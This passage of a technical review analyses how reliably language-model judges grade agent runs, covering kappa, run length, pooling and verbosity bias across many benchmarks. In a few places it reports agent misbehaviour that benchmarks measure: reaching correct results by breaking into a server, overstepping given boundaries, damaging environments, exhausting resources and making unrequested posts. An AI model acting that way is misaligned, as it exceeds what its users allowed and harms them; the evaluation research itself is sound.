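If false alarms cluster in a tenth of the runs, the other runs are unaffected, and the judge becomes much better at grading whole runs. If violations cluster instead, most long runs are clean, and the judge wrongly fails 78% of the clean ones. Raw agreement then collapses, because fewer runs contain a real violation that would make a failing verdict correct despite a false alarm. Step error rates alone therefore can't predict kappa for whole runs, so a team has to measure it on runs of the length it intends to grade.

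Missed violations can cluster too. A judge that doesn't recognise a certain kind of violation will miss every instance, so it is no more likely to catch one when a long run contains many.

Another assumption in the model is that one bad step is enough to fail a run. This is reasonable for a rule such as "never delete the user's files", but not for most questions of success. In AgentProcessBench, even successful runs contain wrong steps, which evidently were corrected by the agents or didn't prevent success. A judge that failed a run for any wrong step would be stricter than the benchmark, and this would affect longer runs more.

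### Judging only the final state

A judge that looks only at the end result makes one decision per run, so it has no step errors to multiply. Its kappa can still fall as long tasks become harder. If every violation left a visible trace in the final state, and the judge kept the model's 10-step error rates on 300-step runs, its raw agreement would be 91% and its kappa 0.47. The step-by-step judge has a lower kappa (0.33) but higher raw agreement (95.8%), even though it passes only 22% of the good runs, compared with 95% for the final-state judge.

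However, the final state may not show how the agent reached it. *OSWorld-Pro* warns that capable agents can reach the correct result by unacceptable means, such as breaking into a server to get the answers. WorldBench catches some side effects by comparing all the other files with their originals. In one of its Italian tasks, the agent marked a case as expired in an outdated register before finding the current one. The current register was correct, but the run failed because the old file had changed. Comparing files exactly adds no false alarms, however many files there are, but it would miss a file that the agent altered and then restored.

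### Turns and episodes in EpiBench

Combining verdicts can also raise agreement. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a chain of questions about scientific papers. Most of the 102 episodes have four to six questions, or turns, and an episode succeeds only if the agent answers all of them correctly. GPT-5.2 grades each answer. To check its grades, Dong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and two human experts grade a 30% sample of the answers from eight agents.

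| Comparison with GPT-5.2 | Turns: agreement | Turns: kappa | Episodes: agreement | Episodes: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Human experts | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

The published success rates imply an average of just under five turns per episode, so the sample contains roughly 245 episodes and 1,170 turns. The two models disagreed on about 15 of those turns but on no episodes. This is possible because a disputed turn affects the episode's verdict only if every other answer in the episode is right. The eight agents succeeded in an average of 19% of episodes, so most disputed turns would have been in episodes that failed on other turns anyway.

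Even so, 15 disputes scattered at random should have changed the verdict on about three episodes. The chance that they would change none is about 4%, which suggests that the disputes were concentrated in episodes with other wrong answers. The judges' perfect agreement on episodes therefore depends partly on the agents' failures. With a stronger agent, a single disputed turn would decide the verdict in more episodes, and the judges might disagree on some of them.

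EpiBench also shows how a mix of easy and hard tasks can make errors look correlated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an agent, answered 62% of the earlier turns and 53% of the final turns correctly. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 9% of episodes, but it completed 15%. Repeating the calculation separately for easy and hard episodes and combining the results gives 14%, so differences in difficulty account for most of the gap.

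These results provide little evidence about judges that read long trajectories. The EpiBench judge checks short answers to objective questions against a fixed rubric, and five turns are far fewer than 300 steps.

### What pooling hides

Papers often report one kappa for a whole validation sample, with short and long runs together. Joining the balanced and skewed tables from the worked example gives a sample of 400 runs:

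| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: pass | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| Reference: fail | 29 | 261 | 290 |
| Total | 117 | 283 | 400 |

Kappa is 0.69 for the joint table, 0.70 for the balanced half and 0.39 for the skewed half. The judge's error rates are the same in both halves, so the joint kappa doesn't misrepresent the judge, but it also doesn't show that a pass is much less reliable on the harder runs. In the joint table, 75% of the judge's passes are correct, compared with 30% in the skewed half.

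Kappa compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Pooled kappa differs from the average of the separate values because pooling affects these two quantities differently. Observed disagreement is averaged, so 15% and 10.5% become 12.75%. Chance disagreement is 50% in one half and about 17% in the other, which averages to 34%, but it is 41% in the joint table. The extra seven points arise because both the judge and the reference pass more runs in the balanced half. Recognising which half is easier therefore raises the judge's pooled kappa.

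This credit can be large enough to push pooled kappa above the value for every group. In the step model, kappa is 0.74 for 10-step runs and 0.33 for 300-step runs, but 0.90 for a sample with equal numbers of both. J doesn't help here, since its pooled value is also 0.90. Nearly all the good runs are short and nearly all the bad ones are long, so the pooled sensitivity of 91% is a poor guide to the 300-step runs, where sensitivity is 22%.

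In an extreme case, a judge could ignore what happened in the run and pass every short run and fail every long one. If 90 of 100 short runs succeed and 10 of 100 long runs do, the judge's raw agreement is 90% and its pooled kappa is 0.80, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial", but its kappa within each group is zero.

The same thing happens when researchers pool different criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric in which criterion A is met 80% of the time and has a kappa of 0.9, while criterion B is met 5% of the time and has a kappa of 0.2. The plain average is 0.55, but they put the pooled kappa near 0.85 and attribute this to A dominating the result. A's greater weight explains only part of the increase. If both raters pass each criterion at the same rate, that weight raises kappa from 0.55 to about 0.74, and the difference between the criteria's pass rates raises it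 further, to 0.89.

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the same 56 agent steps for ten kinds of behaviour. Pooled over all 560 decisions, kappa is 0.30. It is lower for grounding (0.11), reasoning (0.14) and planning (0.22), and higher for retrieval (0.43). Neither rater used the label "learning", so its kappa is undefined, but it still adds 56 agreements to the pooled data. The pooled kappa partly measures whether the raters agree on which behaviours are common.

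Rao and Callison-Burch recommend stating the level of aggregation and, for rubrics with more than a few criteria, reporting kappa for the pooled decisions, for each criterion and for whole items. They also advise against treating the decisions within one item as independent when computing a confidence interval, because a single misreading can affect several criteria. Resampling whole items avoids that assumption. Agent benchmarks also need separate counts for short and long runs, which would expose a judge that works only on the short ones.

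## How accurately judges grade long trajectories

In the step model, the judge is assumed to read every step equally carefully, however long the run, but real judges may not. A long record may be too large to show the judge in full, and the step that decides the verdict can be surrounded by hundreds of routine ones. If judges misread long records more often, kappa will fall on long tasks even where the agents' success rate is unchanged.

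### Error rates on short and long runs

The most direct evidence comes from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) quotes an earlier analysis that split these runs into thirds by length and measured the sensitivity of three judges in each third.

| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest third | Highest possible kappa, longest third |
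|---|---|---|---|
| AER | 84% | 18% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 48% | 0.65 |

The last column is calculated from the sensitivity. Even if a judge never passed a bad run, its kappa could not exceed 2·s1 / (1 + s1), whatever share of the runs succeeded. But raw agreement could barely reflect a loss of sensitivity. On a benchmark where 5% of runs succeed, a fall in sensitivity from 84% to 18% lowers raw agreement by only about three points.

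Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they don't claim that length caused the drop. They also don't report specificity, so J on the short runs and the size of its fall are unknown. The longest third includes "capped" runs, presumably those that reached the step limit. An agent that completes its task but never stops may look unsuccessful for that reason alone.

Long and short runs also tend to come from different agents and tasks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested the 15 judges released with AgentRewardBench and found evidence that nine of them made errors at different rates for different agents on the same tasks (five after a correction for multiple tests). If some agents produce most of the long runs, differences in judge accuracy between long and short runs partly reflect differences between agents. The paper also examines whether judges wrongly pass more failed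 runs on tasks that other agents solved, perhaps because those failures are near misses. If so, specificity could rise with length, since agents seldom solve long tasks and their failures there may be more obvious.

The three judges in the table are also old. All the judges in the original AgentRewardBench study had a precision below 70%. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that its nine-billion-parameter judge reaches an area under the curve of 0.935 on this benchmark, meaning it scores a random successful run higher than a random failed one 93.5% of the time.

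Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, measured accuracy by length with newer judges. The judges had to choose the better of two runs of the same task, and each pair appeared in both orders. This balances the labels, so prevalence can't explain a fall in accuracy. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Accuracy declined more gradually for models that scored each run separately than for those that read both at once.

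However, the top length group must be small, because only pairs of unusually long runs can reach 32,000 tokens. No single run in this benchmark exceeds 30,000 tokens, including its task and tool descriptions. A panel of three language models produced the reference labels, which may also be less reliable on long runs. When two people checked a sample, their kappa was 0.86 for safety refusals and 0.71 for complex planning, where the runs are longer on average.

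No published study appears to report both kappa and the share of successes for each length group. The WorldBench paper reports success by length, but its kappas of 0.76 to 0.81 between judges and people, measured on 400 items, pool all lengths. The existing evidence can show that judges do worse on long runs in some collections, but it can't separate the effect of length from those of task difficulty, the choice of agents or label quality. It also can't show how much of a fall in kappa comes from worse judging and how much from rarer successes.

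Careful selection of runs would help, because successful runs are usually shorter. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore included long successes and short failures among its office tasks. Ameur and colleagues have registered an experiment that would vary how the same trajectory is presented to the judge, but have not run it yet.

### AgentHorizon: good work on the wrong request

AgentHorizon tests judges only on long recordings. Lù and colleagues had annotators write pairs of closely related instructions that differ in a requirement affecting success, then carry out both. Each recording is a candidate success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other, because the annotator competently completed a slightly different task. Most failed recordings therefore look as long, tidy and complete as the successful ones.

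The 425 pairs yielded 850 recordings. Reviewers kept all 850 swapped items but dropped 327 of the 850 matched ones because of doubts they could not resolve. That left 1,373 items, of which 523 are successes. The median item has 121 steps and the longest has 358.

The dropped items show how hard long tasks are to label, since reviewers rejected 38% of the results even when people recorded tasks that annotators had designed. Removing the doubtful cases also leaves successes that are clearer than those a judge would see in practice, which probably inflates the judge's measured sensitivity. Lù and colleagues did not measure agreement between independent annotators.

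They set aside 162 items for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open-weight models, acting as agentic judges, each gave eight verdicts per item. The 528 items with at most 18 of 24 verdicts correct form the harder part, and the other 683 form the easier part.

The paper doesn't report accuracy by length, but it gives the lengths of the items in each part. The median is 122 steps in the harder part and 118 in the easier one, and the 90th percentiles are 195 and 179. Every judge scored lower on the harder part, by 9 to 41 points. If length were the main source of difficulty within this range, the harder items should be much longer, so the subtlety of the mismatch probably matters more. Because nearly all the recordings are long, the comparison doesn't show whether the judges would do better on runs of ten steps.

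The table shows the results on the harder part, in percent.

| Model | Agentic: sensitivity | Agentic: specificity | Agentic: balanced accuracy | Direct: sensitivity | Direct: specificity | Direct: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 84.7 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 | – | – | – |
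| Qwen 3.6 27B | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 85.9 | 47.2 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 77.1 | 52.2 | 64.6 | 95.2 | 43.9 | 69.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.2 | 61.1 | 52.2 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58.6 | 45.5 | 52.1 | 64.8 | 42.5 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 70.5 | 28.2 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.7 | 31.9 | 46.8 | 63.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
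| Qwen 3.5 9B | – | – | – | 91.2 | 49.5 | 70.3 |

A judge that gives every item the same verdict scores 50%. Some models score below that. Missing and malformed verdicts count as errors for both classes, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model passes bad runs more often than good ones.

The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, has a J of 0.62, which is also its kappa when half the runs succeed. If it kept the same error rates on a benchmark where 5% of runs succeed, its kappa would fall to 0.35, while its raw agreement would rise from 81% to 89%. The measured success rate would be 13%, and only 27% of the runs the judge passed would be real successes.

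These figures come from items chosen because judges found them difficult. Across both parts, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy is about 87%, or a kappa of about 0.74 on balanced runs. Its false-pass rate may also be lower on real agents' runs. Lù and colleagues point out that the failures they used are all near misses, whereas agents also crash, stall and repeat themselves, and those failures should be easier to recognise.

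The leading models in the table date from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the AgentHorizon results may not show the best that current judges can do.

### What judges overlook

To check that the recordings don't give away the answer, Lù and colleagues removed parts of the input to Qwen 3.6 27B. Without the instruction, the model passed about 99% of recordings, including the failures. This was reasonable, since the runs all look finished and the model had no instruction to compare them with.

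In another version of this test, Qwen had the instruction but saw only the final screenshot. It passed 41% of the successes and 43% of the failures, so its verdicts did not distinguish the two. In a version with the instruction and the written log of actions but no screenshots, it passed 82% of the successes and 66% of the failures. So for most of these tasks, the evidence is spread across earlier screens, and a judge that sees only the last one will miss it.

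In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) studied the same weakness with exact labels by inserting one fault into each of a set of correct runs from a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. Its input was identical for each faulty run and the clean run it came from, so the judge must have flagged the clean versions at the same rate, which makes J exactly zero.

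When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs, so the model could do the task once it had the evidence. Checking each step may not work as well on messy runs of several hundred steps, where even a very low rate of false alarms per step adds up.

Unrequested actions can be hard to notice because the requested result is also there. In one AgentHorizon item, the recording shows a project-management task being completed in Trello and Slack, but also an unrequested post to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the recording as a pass and GPT-5.5 graded it as a fail. In another item, with 195 steps, Opus missed that the person had published changelog text nobody had asked for.

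Lù and colleagues report that judges had the most trouble with such side effects. GPT-5.5 correctly identified only 24% of them, compared with 78% of critical mistakes, and no other agentic judge exceeded 13%. However, an answer counted as correct only if the judge both rejected the run and named the right type of failure. GPT-5.5 scored low mostly because it failed to name the right type. The harder part contains 301 failures, including 107 side effects, and GPT-5.5 wrongly passed only about 30 of the 301. Even if all 30 were side effects, it would have rejected 72% of the side effects.

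A judge can also find a real deviation and give it too much weight. Opus marked a run as failed because the person had cloned a repository into GitHub Desktop's default folder instead of the folder named in the instruction. GPT-5.5 and the reviewers accepted the run.

Wang, Hu and colleagues describe two further problems that depend on the order of events. When a user changes the request partway through, weak judges often prefer the run that completes the original plan. When a safety violation follows a long series of helpful turns, judges often fail to penalise it. In both cases, the judge gives earlier work too much weight relative to later events. Telling judges to concentrate on one part of the record would fix one kind of error and worsen another.

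### When tools help a judge

Agentic judges can search for scattered evidence, but this did not help most models in AgentHorizon much. Eight models were tested as both agentic and direct judges. On the harder part, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12 points, but no other model gained more than three, and four did better without tools.

For the harder part, Lù and colleagues selected items on which other agentic judges had done badly, which may put agentic judges at a disadvantage. The easier part has the opposite bias. GPT-5.5 again gained from tools on these items (92.6% compared with 84.4%), but five of the other seven models scored at least two points higher as direct judges. So the selection doesn't explain why tools failed to help those five.

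Tools also changed the kind of errors judges made. With tools, five of the eight models accepted fewer successes and rejected more failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy was nearly the same with and without tools. But if 5% of runs succeeded, its kappa would be 0.31 with tools and 0.24 without, because false passes lower kappa more when successes are rare.

When judging with tools, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 images per recording on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30, and Gemma 4 31B opened one, the minimum the prompt asked for. Gemma was in effect judging from the written log, and its balanced accuracy was 13 points lower than when it judged directly. Gemini opened more images than GPT-5.5 but scored lower, so opening more images does not guarantee a better verdict.

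Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. With the same prompt and items, GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex and 77.2% in OpenCode. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. A model's kappa in one harness may therefore be a poor estimate of its kappa in another.

Direct judges that saw less detail did not clearly grade worse. The four with the highest balanced accuracy all received screenshots merged four to an image, but they were different models from the judges that received separate screenshots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging. After trying many designs, *OSWorld-Pro* also chose to show its judge the whole trajectory in a single request.

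Tools helped much more in AJ-Bench, where judges could inspect the environment itself. Shi and colleagues collected 516 runs of 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office programs. For every domain except web research, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, then let the judge inspect it. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 score from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77. GPT-5 mini gained most on PowerPoint tasks (0.45 to 0.76) and least on database tasks (0.66 to 0.67).

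AgentHorizon's agentic judges can only search the same recording that the direct judges receive. AJ-Bench's tools give the judge new evidence, since it can open the finished document and check a value that never appeared in the trajectory. F1 rose as Shi and colleagues allowed the judge more turns to collect this evidence. Access to new evidence probably explains much of the difference in results between the two benchmarks, although Shi and colleagues compared only two models with and without tools.

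F1 also makes it hard to tell how good these judges are. If half the runs succeed, a program that accepts every run has an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.72 may be only a small improvement on that. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 0.61, perhaps because it rejected answers it could not verify. Shi and colleagues don't report sensitivity and specificity, so the results can't be converted to kappa.

Agentic judges can do well on long runs when the question is narrow. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the boundaries they were given, and its agentic judge looks for actions outside them. To check the judge, an expert labelled 100 long runs that had failed the benchmark's mechanical checks. The judge had flagged half of them. The expert found 36 violations, all in flagged runs. *ScopeBench* estimates the judge's specificity at 90.5% after weighting flagged and unflagged runs by their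 real frequency.

Those numbers imply that the judge flags about 27% of such runs and that its kappa is about 0.79. The perfect detection rate is uncertain, because finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 7% among unflagged runs. At 7%, the judge would catch only about 79% of all violations.

On an earlier set of runs, the same judge's specificity was 65.4%. Eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two of the five human annotators had also flagged, so a judge's specificity depends on the share of borderline runs in the sample.

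### Rare violations in long logs

Of these papers, only *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* directly links low kappas to long records. Three annotators labelled 200 runs by coding agents for four kinds of misbehaviour, and the paper compares their majority verdicts with those of three judges. Each cell gives raw agreement, then kappa.

| Misbehaviour | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
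| Reading too few or too many files | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| Not following the instruction | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
| Damaging the environment | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| Exhausting resources | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Claude and DeepSeek were poor judges in both the first and second rows. The paper attributes most of the negative kappas to the rarity of violations, but that can't explain these results. In the first row, all three judges faced the same labels, and Gemini's kappa was 0.85. In the second, Gemini's figures imply a chance agreement of only 56%, which is far too low for violations to be rare.

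Violations in the last two rows are so rare that only one set of whole-number counts fits the published figures for all three judges. By those counts, the annotators found one run with environment damage, which every judge missed, and three runs that exhausted resources. Gemini and Claude missed all three, while DeepSeek caught two but also flagged 103 of the 197 clean runs.

One and three violations are far too few to estimate sensitivity, so these kappas are almost no guide to how well the judges detect such behaviour. The sample does contain enough clean runs to measure false alarms. Gemini flagged 14 runs for environment damage, all of them clean according to the annotators. Gemini also judged the runs in the paper's main results, which include environment damage in up to 53% of runs for one combination of agent and model, and the human check provides no evidence that those flags are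 correct.

The researchers read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs. They hypothesize that the accumulated context makes it hard to keep track of resource use, but give no counts of disagreements by log length. For Gemini, 24 of the 28 disagreements in the last two rows were false alarms. If these false alarms were concentrated in long logs, they would fit the step model.

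Different grading standards could also produce this pattern. The annotators' guidelines required them to label ambiguous cases of resource exhaustion as clean, but the judge's prompt had no such rule and listed an unreasonable number of steps as a sign of exhaustion. Cases that are borderline because of their step count tend to be long, so even a judge that interpreted every line of the log correctly would disagree with the annotators mostly on long runs.

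### Grading the result and grading the route

An agent's trajectory may also be harder for a judge to grade than its result. In *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 graded both on a scale from 1 to 5, and human experts did the same for six agents on 30 tasks. For every agent, kappa between GPT-4.1 and the experts was above 0.85 for results and above 0.78 for trajectories.

These are weighted kappas, in which each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size. A one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference, so the values can't be compared with pass/fail kappas. The experts also used the same rubric and prompts as the judge, which should bring their grades closer together.

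The judge also gets more help scoring results than trajectories. A second agent follows a validated plan while the agent under test runs, and produces a reference answer. Yin and colleagues explain that the judge mostly has to allow for differences in format when it compares results with this answer. A trajectory is harder to compare with the reference because the plan is only one of several valid routes. That alone could account for the gap of 0.07. The validated plans average just 5.4 tool calls, so these scores are weak evidence of how well judges grade runs of a hundred steps or more.

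## Verbose agents and padded trajectories

Some agents comment on every click and finish with a long report, while others do the same work and write very little. If a judge makes different errors on the two styles, the benchmark will partly measure style.

### Three kinds of length

A trajectory can be long because it has many steps, because the agent writes a lot at each step, or because the final answer is long. Each of these can affect the judge's verdict differently.

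Extra steps give a step-by-step judge more chances to raise a false alarm, and they may also be faults in themselves. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) told their judges to flag unnecessary repetition as an error, so a padded run should score worse there. A judge that decides only whether the task succeeded should ignore the repetition unless it changed something, for example by placing an order twice.

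If an agent writes a lot at each step, the decisive action may be one line in a page of commentary. The evidence that judges miss such actions is indirect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench. Language models that gave written verdicts had F1 scores of 84–90% for detecting needless repetition but only 27–34% for detecting unintended side effects. Rarity explains some of this gap. Only 19 runs had side effects, and at that prevalence a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would have an F1 of 49%. But Kev-4B, a model that returns probabilities, had an area under the curve of 0.93 for repetition and 0.62 for side effects, where 0.5 is chance. That measure doesn't depend on prevalence, so side effects were harder to detect for this judge at least.

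Wordiness may not be the reason, since the judges saw no screenshots and at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step. That limit removes much of the difference between terse and verbose agents, along with anything important after the 400th character. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a more selective method, which replaces output that repeats an earlier step with a short marker, then shortens the longest remaining outputs until the record fits. This works well for copied text, but the first stage would miss repetition in new words.

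A longer final answer contains more claims to check, so a strict judge has more opportunities to find an error or imagine one. It can also look thorough, which may sway a lenient judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges of code give too much credit for tidy structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. In one case the judge gave 4 out of 5 and a human gave 2. Short answers are risky too. Another judge failed an agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

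### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose a terse agent and a verbose agent each truly pass 40% of tasks. The judge recognises 90% of the good runs from both. It rejects 95% of the terse agent's failures but only 85% of the verbose agent's, perhaps because the longer reports look more convincing. The reported scores are

terse: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39%,

verbose: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 45%.

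| | Terse agent | Verbose agent | Both, equal numbers of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Reported success rate | 39% | 45% | 42% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 87% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The verbose agent leads by six points without being any better. To match its score, the terse agent would need a true success rate of 47%. Running more tasks doesn't remove the lead, because it comes from bias, not chance. With about 520 tasks per agent, the lead would be statistically significant in a standard test for two independent samples.

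The pooled kappa of 0.79 would not reveal the problem on its own, and a small validation sample might not either. If people labelled 50 runs from each agent, about 30 of each agent's runs would be failures, and the judge would wrongly pass one or two of the terse agent's failures and four or five of the verbose agent's. Correcting both scores with the pooled error rates would widen the gap to 7.5 points.

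The false lead equals the difference in specificity multiplied by the share of runs that fail, so it grows on harder benchmarks. If both agents truly passed 5% of tasks, the judge would pass 9% of the terse agent's runs, with a kappa of 0.61, and 19% of the verbose agent's runs, with a kappa of 0.33.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that real judges' error rates differ between agents, but we can't tell from that result whether verbosity is the cause.

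### What BabelJudge has tested

A direct way to test for verbosity bias is to add text that contributes nothing and see whether the verdict changes. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts with a good answer, damages it in a known way and asks a judge to choose between the two versions. In one test, the damage consists of repeated sentences, so the worse answer is longer.

The only judge tested was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B. It preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of English verdicts, 17.5% of Arabic and Swahili verdicts, and 25% of Hindi verdicts. Each percentage comes from 40 verdicts on ten original answers, so the difference between English and Hindi is 3 verdicts versus 10. The padding was also light, since both severity levels add just one repeated sentence by the published formula. KC combines several biases into one reliability score, but it includes a verbosity penalty only if the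 judge picks the padded answer more than half the time, which didn't happen in any of the four languages.

These results are all for text. For agents, BabelJudge defines a similar test that appends redundant steps to a correct trajectory and counts how often the judge prefers the longer version. The paper reports no results for this test or for its eight other ways of damaging a trajectory, so it doesn't yet show whether padding an agent's run changes a judge's verdict.

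The agent test would also leave the two-agent problem unresolved. It compares two trajectories, whereas most benchmarks grade each run separately, and it pads only correct runs, so it can't show whether padding helps a failed run pass. A more useful test would pad both successful and failed runs without changing their outcomes, and have the judge grade every run with and without the padding. The change in the judge's pass rate would show the effect on sensitivity for successful runs and on specificity for failed runs. Mohammadi recommends the same kind of paired comparison for runs with inserted faults.

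### From short chat answers to long outputs

On MT-Bench, *Reliability without Validity* found almost no verbosity bias. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Research from 2023 and 2024 did find this bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews several studies in which GPT-4 favoured longer answers of similar quality, and one in which judges preferred long answers even when those answers were wrong.

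Newer judges may be less biased, but a correlation with length is hard to interpret. If the better answers in a sample tend to be longer, a fair judge will prefer longer answers, and a correlation of zero could mean that the judge penalises length. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) separates length from quality by pairing 50 answers with expanded versions that add detail but no new facts. Three judges tended to prefer the expansions, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the originals, at −0.12. Some recent judges still reward length when the facts stay the same.

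Results on chat answers may not carry over to agents. MT-Bench answers average 194 tokens, so a judge can easily process the whole text, and padding stands out next to a shorter answer. A judge that grades a single long run has no shorter run to compare it with.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of longer material. It covers outputs that average about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. The researchers divided each of six datasets into quarters by length and measured the accuracy of four judges in each quarter. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets and was highest in the second quarter on another. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and there was no clear pattern on the medical reviews.

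One of the three datasets with a decline resembles agent grading because the judge reads a long chain of reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. But long chains may end in wrong answers more often, which alone would lower a lenient judge's accuracy. Giving judges a reference answer raised average accuracy on this dataset from 55% to 82%, so not knowing the right answer caused much of the difficulty.

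For the datasets that compare outputs, Chen and colleagues grouped pairs by average length. This shows how well judges handle long material, but not whether they prefer the longer of two outputs. One of their cases, however, involves an answer that only looked thorough. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general simulation methods, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and human graders gave it 5.87.

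Multi-turn conversations are closer to agent runs. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulates customer complaints and has GPT-5 grade how fairly the service agent treated the customer. Longer responses had no advantage once the analysis controlled for the agent and the scenario, which is evidence against a simple reward for length. However, controlling for the agent removes the differences between habitually terse and habitually verbose agents, which could distort a ranking. Within one agent's conversations, the long ones may also be those where the customer was hardest to satisfy, which could hide a small reward for length.

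### When longer answers are also better

Agents that write more may also be more capable. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests thirteen models on 413 questions about US law. An answer counts as correct only if its citations are valid and it meets every criterion on its rubric, about nine on average. The table shows how four per-model averages correlate with accuracy. The last three correlations are recalculated from the published averages.

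| Average per question | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words in the final answer | about 0.7 |
| Turns taken by the agent | −0.11 |
| Tool calls | −0.03 |
| Legal authorities cited | 0.90 |

Accuracy rises with answer length across models, but not with the number of turns. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 42.9%, and took the fewest turns, about 12 per question. Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 turns per question and got 15.5% right. The judge receives only the submitted answer, so extra turns can't directly influence its verdict.

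Drozdov and colleagues attribute the correlation with answer length to capability. GPT-5.5 came second with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with about 2,320. Attorneys' answers average 536 words. In the answers Drozdov and colleagues read, much of the models' extra length consisted of headings, background and undisputed legal points. The high correlation with authorities cited supports the capability explanation, because the rubrics require specific authorities and an answer that covers more of them is usually longer.

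But their data can't rule out a lenient judge. They compared GPT-5.4's verdicts with those of attorneys on 341 rubric items from 45 answers, and kappa was 0.715. The judge accepted about 17% of the criteria that most attorneys considered unmet. They did not report this rate separately for short and long answers. If it were 10% for short answers and 25% for long ones, a long answer missing one criterion would be much more likely to pass than a similar short one. Removing the background material from long answers and grading them again would test whether the padding makes the judge more lenient.

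### Longer steps in Counsel

Pisupati and colleagues compared the length of two agents' output on customer-service tasks. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B took similar numbers of steps (p = 0.929), but Qwen3 wrote more at each step. Average length differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers concluded that length bias was not a concern. However, that figure measures how much the agents' output differs in length, not how much length affects the judges' verdicts.

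Their human reviews allow a rough check. Three judges flagged steps that they considered wrong, and annotators marked each flag as justified or not.

| Agent | Justified flags | Unjustified flags | Share unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 430 | 124 | 22% |
| Qwen3 (longer steps) | 311 | 139 | 31% |

The judges appear less reliable on Qwen3, the wordier agent, mostly because it received fewer justified flags. If Qwen3 had received the same 124 unjustified flags as GPT-OSS-20B, the unjustified share would still have been 29%. Qwen3's 15 additional unjustified flags come from a single judge, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort, which raised 23 on GPT-OSS-20B and 38 on Qwen3. The counts for the other two judges hardly changed.

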